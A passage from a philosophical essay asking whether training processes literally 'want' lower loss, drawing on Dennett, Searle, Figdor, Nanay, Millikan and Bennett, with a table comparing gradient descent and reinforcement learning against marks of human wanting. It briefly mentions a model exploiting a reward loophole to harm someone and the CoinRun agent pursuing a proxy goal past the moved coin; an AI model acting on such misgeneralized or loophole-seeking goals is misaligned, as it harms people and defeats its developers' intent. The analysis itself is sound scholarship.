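Dennett doesn't say how much predictive success is enough. "Widely predictable" could mean predictable in many training runs or on many questions about one run. Training is widely predictable in the first sense, since the loss nearly always falls over a long enough stretch. It is much less predictable in the second. If we know that a woman wants to catch a train, we can predict which way she will walk, what she will ask a stranger and what she will do if the road is closed. But if we describe training as wanting lower loss, we still can't predict which of several models with zero loss it will produce.

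If we accept Dennett's definition anyway, training has a stance-relative goal, meaning that attributing the goal is justified only because it leads to successful predictions. Training can have such a goal to a greater or lesser degree, because predictions can be more or less successful. The goal can also hold for one question about a run and not for another. Attributing it doesn't imply that training feels anything or is responsible for what it does. If a reward has a loophole and the trained model then harms someone, "training wanted the reward" may help explain the harm, but people chose the reward and released the model.

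Different stance-relative goals can also fit the same training run equally well. If a developer doubles the loss and halves the step size, gradient descent makes exactly the same updates as before. We could say that training now wants lower loss twice as much but acts half as boldly, and nothing in the run could show which description is right. Barrett and Dherin's result is a less trivial example. With a moderate step size, "it wants only lower loss and takes long steps" predicts nearly the same path as "it wants lower loss and gentle slopes and takes tiny steps."

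Dennett accepts such cases and calls his position a milder sort of realism. When a person's behaviour is confused enough, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. But when and why this happens is "itself a matter of objective fact". In the example of the doubled loss, simple algebra shows why the strength of the desire is undetermined, and that both descriptions predict a falling loss if either does.

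*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is more sceptical. It concludes that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, because many goals can explain the same behaviour. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and we could add details to the goal without end. With a second mouse, the calculations soon become impractical because each mouse's best move depends on how the other one reasons. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

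The paper also argues that looking inside a network may not reveal its goal. In an experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two classification tasks. Other classifiers did no better than chance at identifying, from the raw parameters, which task each network had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, because the paper grants that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier used, and because on Butlin's account, networks trained in this way have no goals.

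One reply, which the paper discusses, is that measures of goals can be useful in practice even if goals are elusive in theory. The paper accepts this as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are suitable. Dennett would also object to inferring "not objective" from "relative to an observer's model", since the score of a forecast doesn't depend on who checks it. For training, the written formula also removes some of the ambiguity in the mouse's case, but the goal could still be lower loss on the current batch, on all the data, or only on data that training takes as given.

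### A test for metaphor

We can also ask, without defining a goal, what normally follows from a person's wanting something. She tries other means if the first one fails, looks ahead, corrects her mistakes, and persists when something blocks her way. The more of these conclusions we can draw about a training process, the less metaphorical it is to say that the process "wants" something.

| What we would expect of a person | Gradient descent on fixed data | Reinforcement learning with value estimates |
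|---|---|---|
| Tries other means | No. It repeats one rule, even when every step overshoots | Partly. It reinforces whatever scores well among the things the model tries |
| Looks ahead | No. It only extends the current slope | Partly. It estimates the reward still to come |
| Corrects mistakes | In the model's outputs, but not in its own step size | Often, but some false estimates last |
| Persists when blocked | Only if the slope leads round the obstacle | Only if the model happens to try a way round |

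Two of the earlier examples show how limited this persistence is. In the regression problem with many solutions, if a developer holds θ₂ at 0, gradient descent moves θ₁ towards 5 instead, and the loss still approaches zero. But in the model that multiplies its input by both *a* and *b*, if both start at 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent never moves and the loss stays at 0.5. If both started at 0.01, it would reach a loss of almost zero. A person who wanted a lower loss and was stuck would soon try a small change like this.

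Developers reduce the step size when training diverges, repair faulty rewards and restart failed runs. If "training" includes these people, it literally wants lower loss, but only because they want it. This may be one reason why "training wants lower loss" sounds natural to people who work on training every day.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor would object to using people as the standard. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she defends literalism, the view that biologists who write that neurons prefer something or that bacteria decide usually mean it literally. Part of her evidence is that mathematical models of human decisions also fit the choices of much simpler creatures, such as fruit flies. Her approach would give the most support to literal language about training that uses value estimates, such as saying that the process expects a reward, because researchers also use reinforcement learning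 algorithms to explain how people and other animals learn the value of actions. To say literally that gradient descent on labelled data wants something, a literalist would need a model of human wanting that also fits gradient descent.

### Original and derived goals

Searle and others distinguish original intentionality, which a thought has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which words get from the person who uses them. A shopping list is about milk only because the person who wrote it was thinking of milk. By this distinction, any goal that training has is derived from its developers.

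Dennett agreed that the goals of machines are derived, but argued that ours are too, because natural selection designed us. A shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. In his view, people are survival machines for their genes, and what our thoughts are about depends on the purposes for which selection shaped us. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this idea as too radical, since the biology behind it was not controversial.

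Bennett objects that people attributed beliefs and desires to one another for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He thinks an animal's behavior in different surroundings is enough to justify the attribution, whatever its origin. Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that Dennett's claim also depends on disputed biology. One problem is that selection may only eliminate animals, without explaining why the survivors have their traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, her brother lacks it and dies, and she passes it on to her daughter. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and that the brother's death is irrelevant. Other philosophers reply that selection does help explain traits when its effects build up over many generations.

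Nanay's other objection concerns what makes two organs the same type. A person's heart can get its function from selection among ancestral hearts only if all of them belong to one type. Defining that type by its function makes the explanation circular. Defining it by shape would exclude malformed hearts, which are still hearts. Defining it by common descent would put an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

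The parallel claim about trained models is that any goals they have come from training, and through training from the developers. Nanay's objections have less force here. Gradient descent changes the parameters of one network rather than choosing among finished models and discarding the rest, so the history of updates helps explain why that network has the parameters it has. The network that went through training is also the one whose behaviour we want to explain, so we don't need to match it with its ancestors. Population-based training is an exception because it also discards some learners and copies others.

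A derived goal may differ from the goal it derives from. The CoinRun agent, for example, often ran past the coin once the researchers had moved it. By Millikan's method, the function of the agent's running would be to reach the coin. To decide what a frog's eye signals to its tongue, she asks what helped past frogs survive, which was food rather than dark specks on the retina. Similarly, the agent was rewarded in training for touching the coin, and reaching the right-hand end only coincided with that. But Bennett's method takes account of what an animal passes up, and the agent passed up the coin, so by his method we would say that it wanted to reach the right-hand end.
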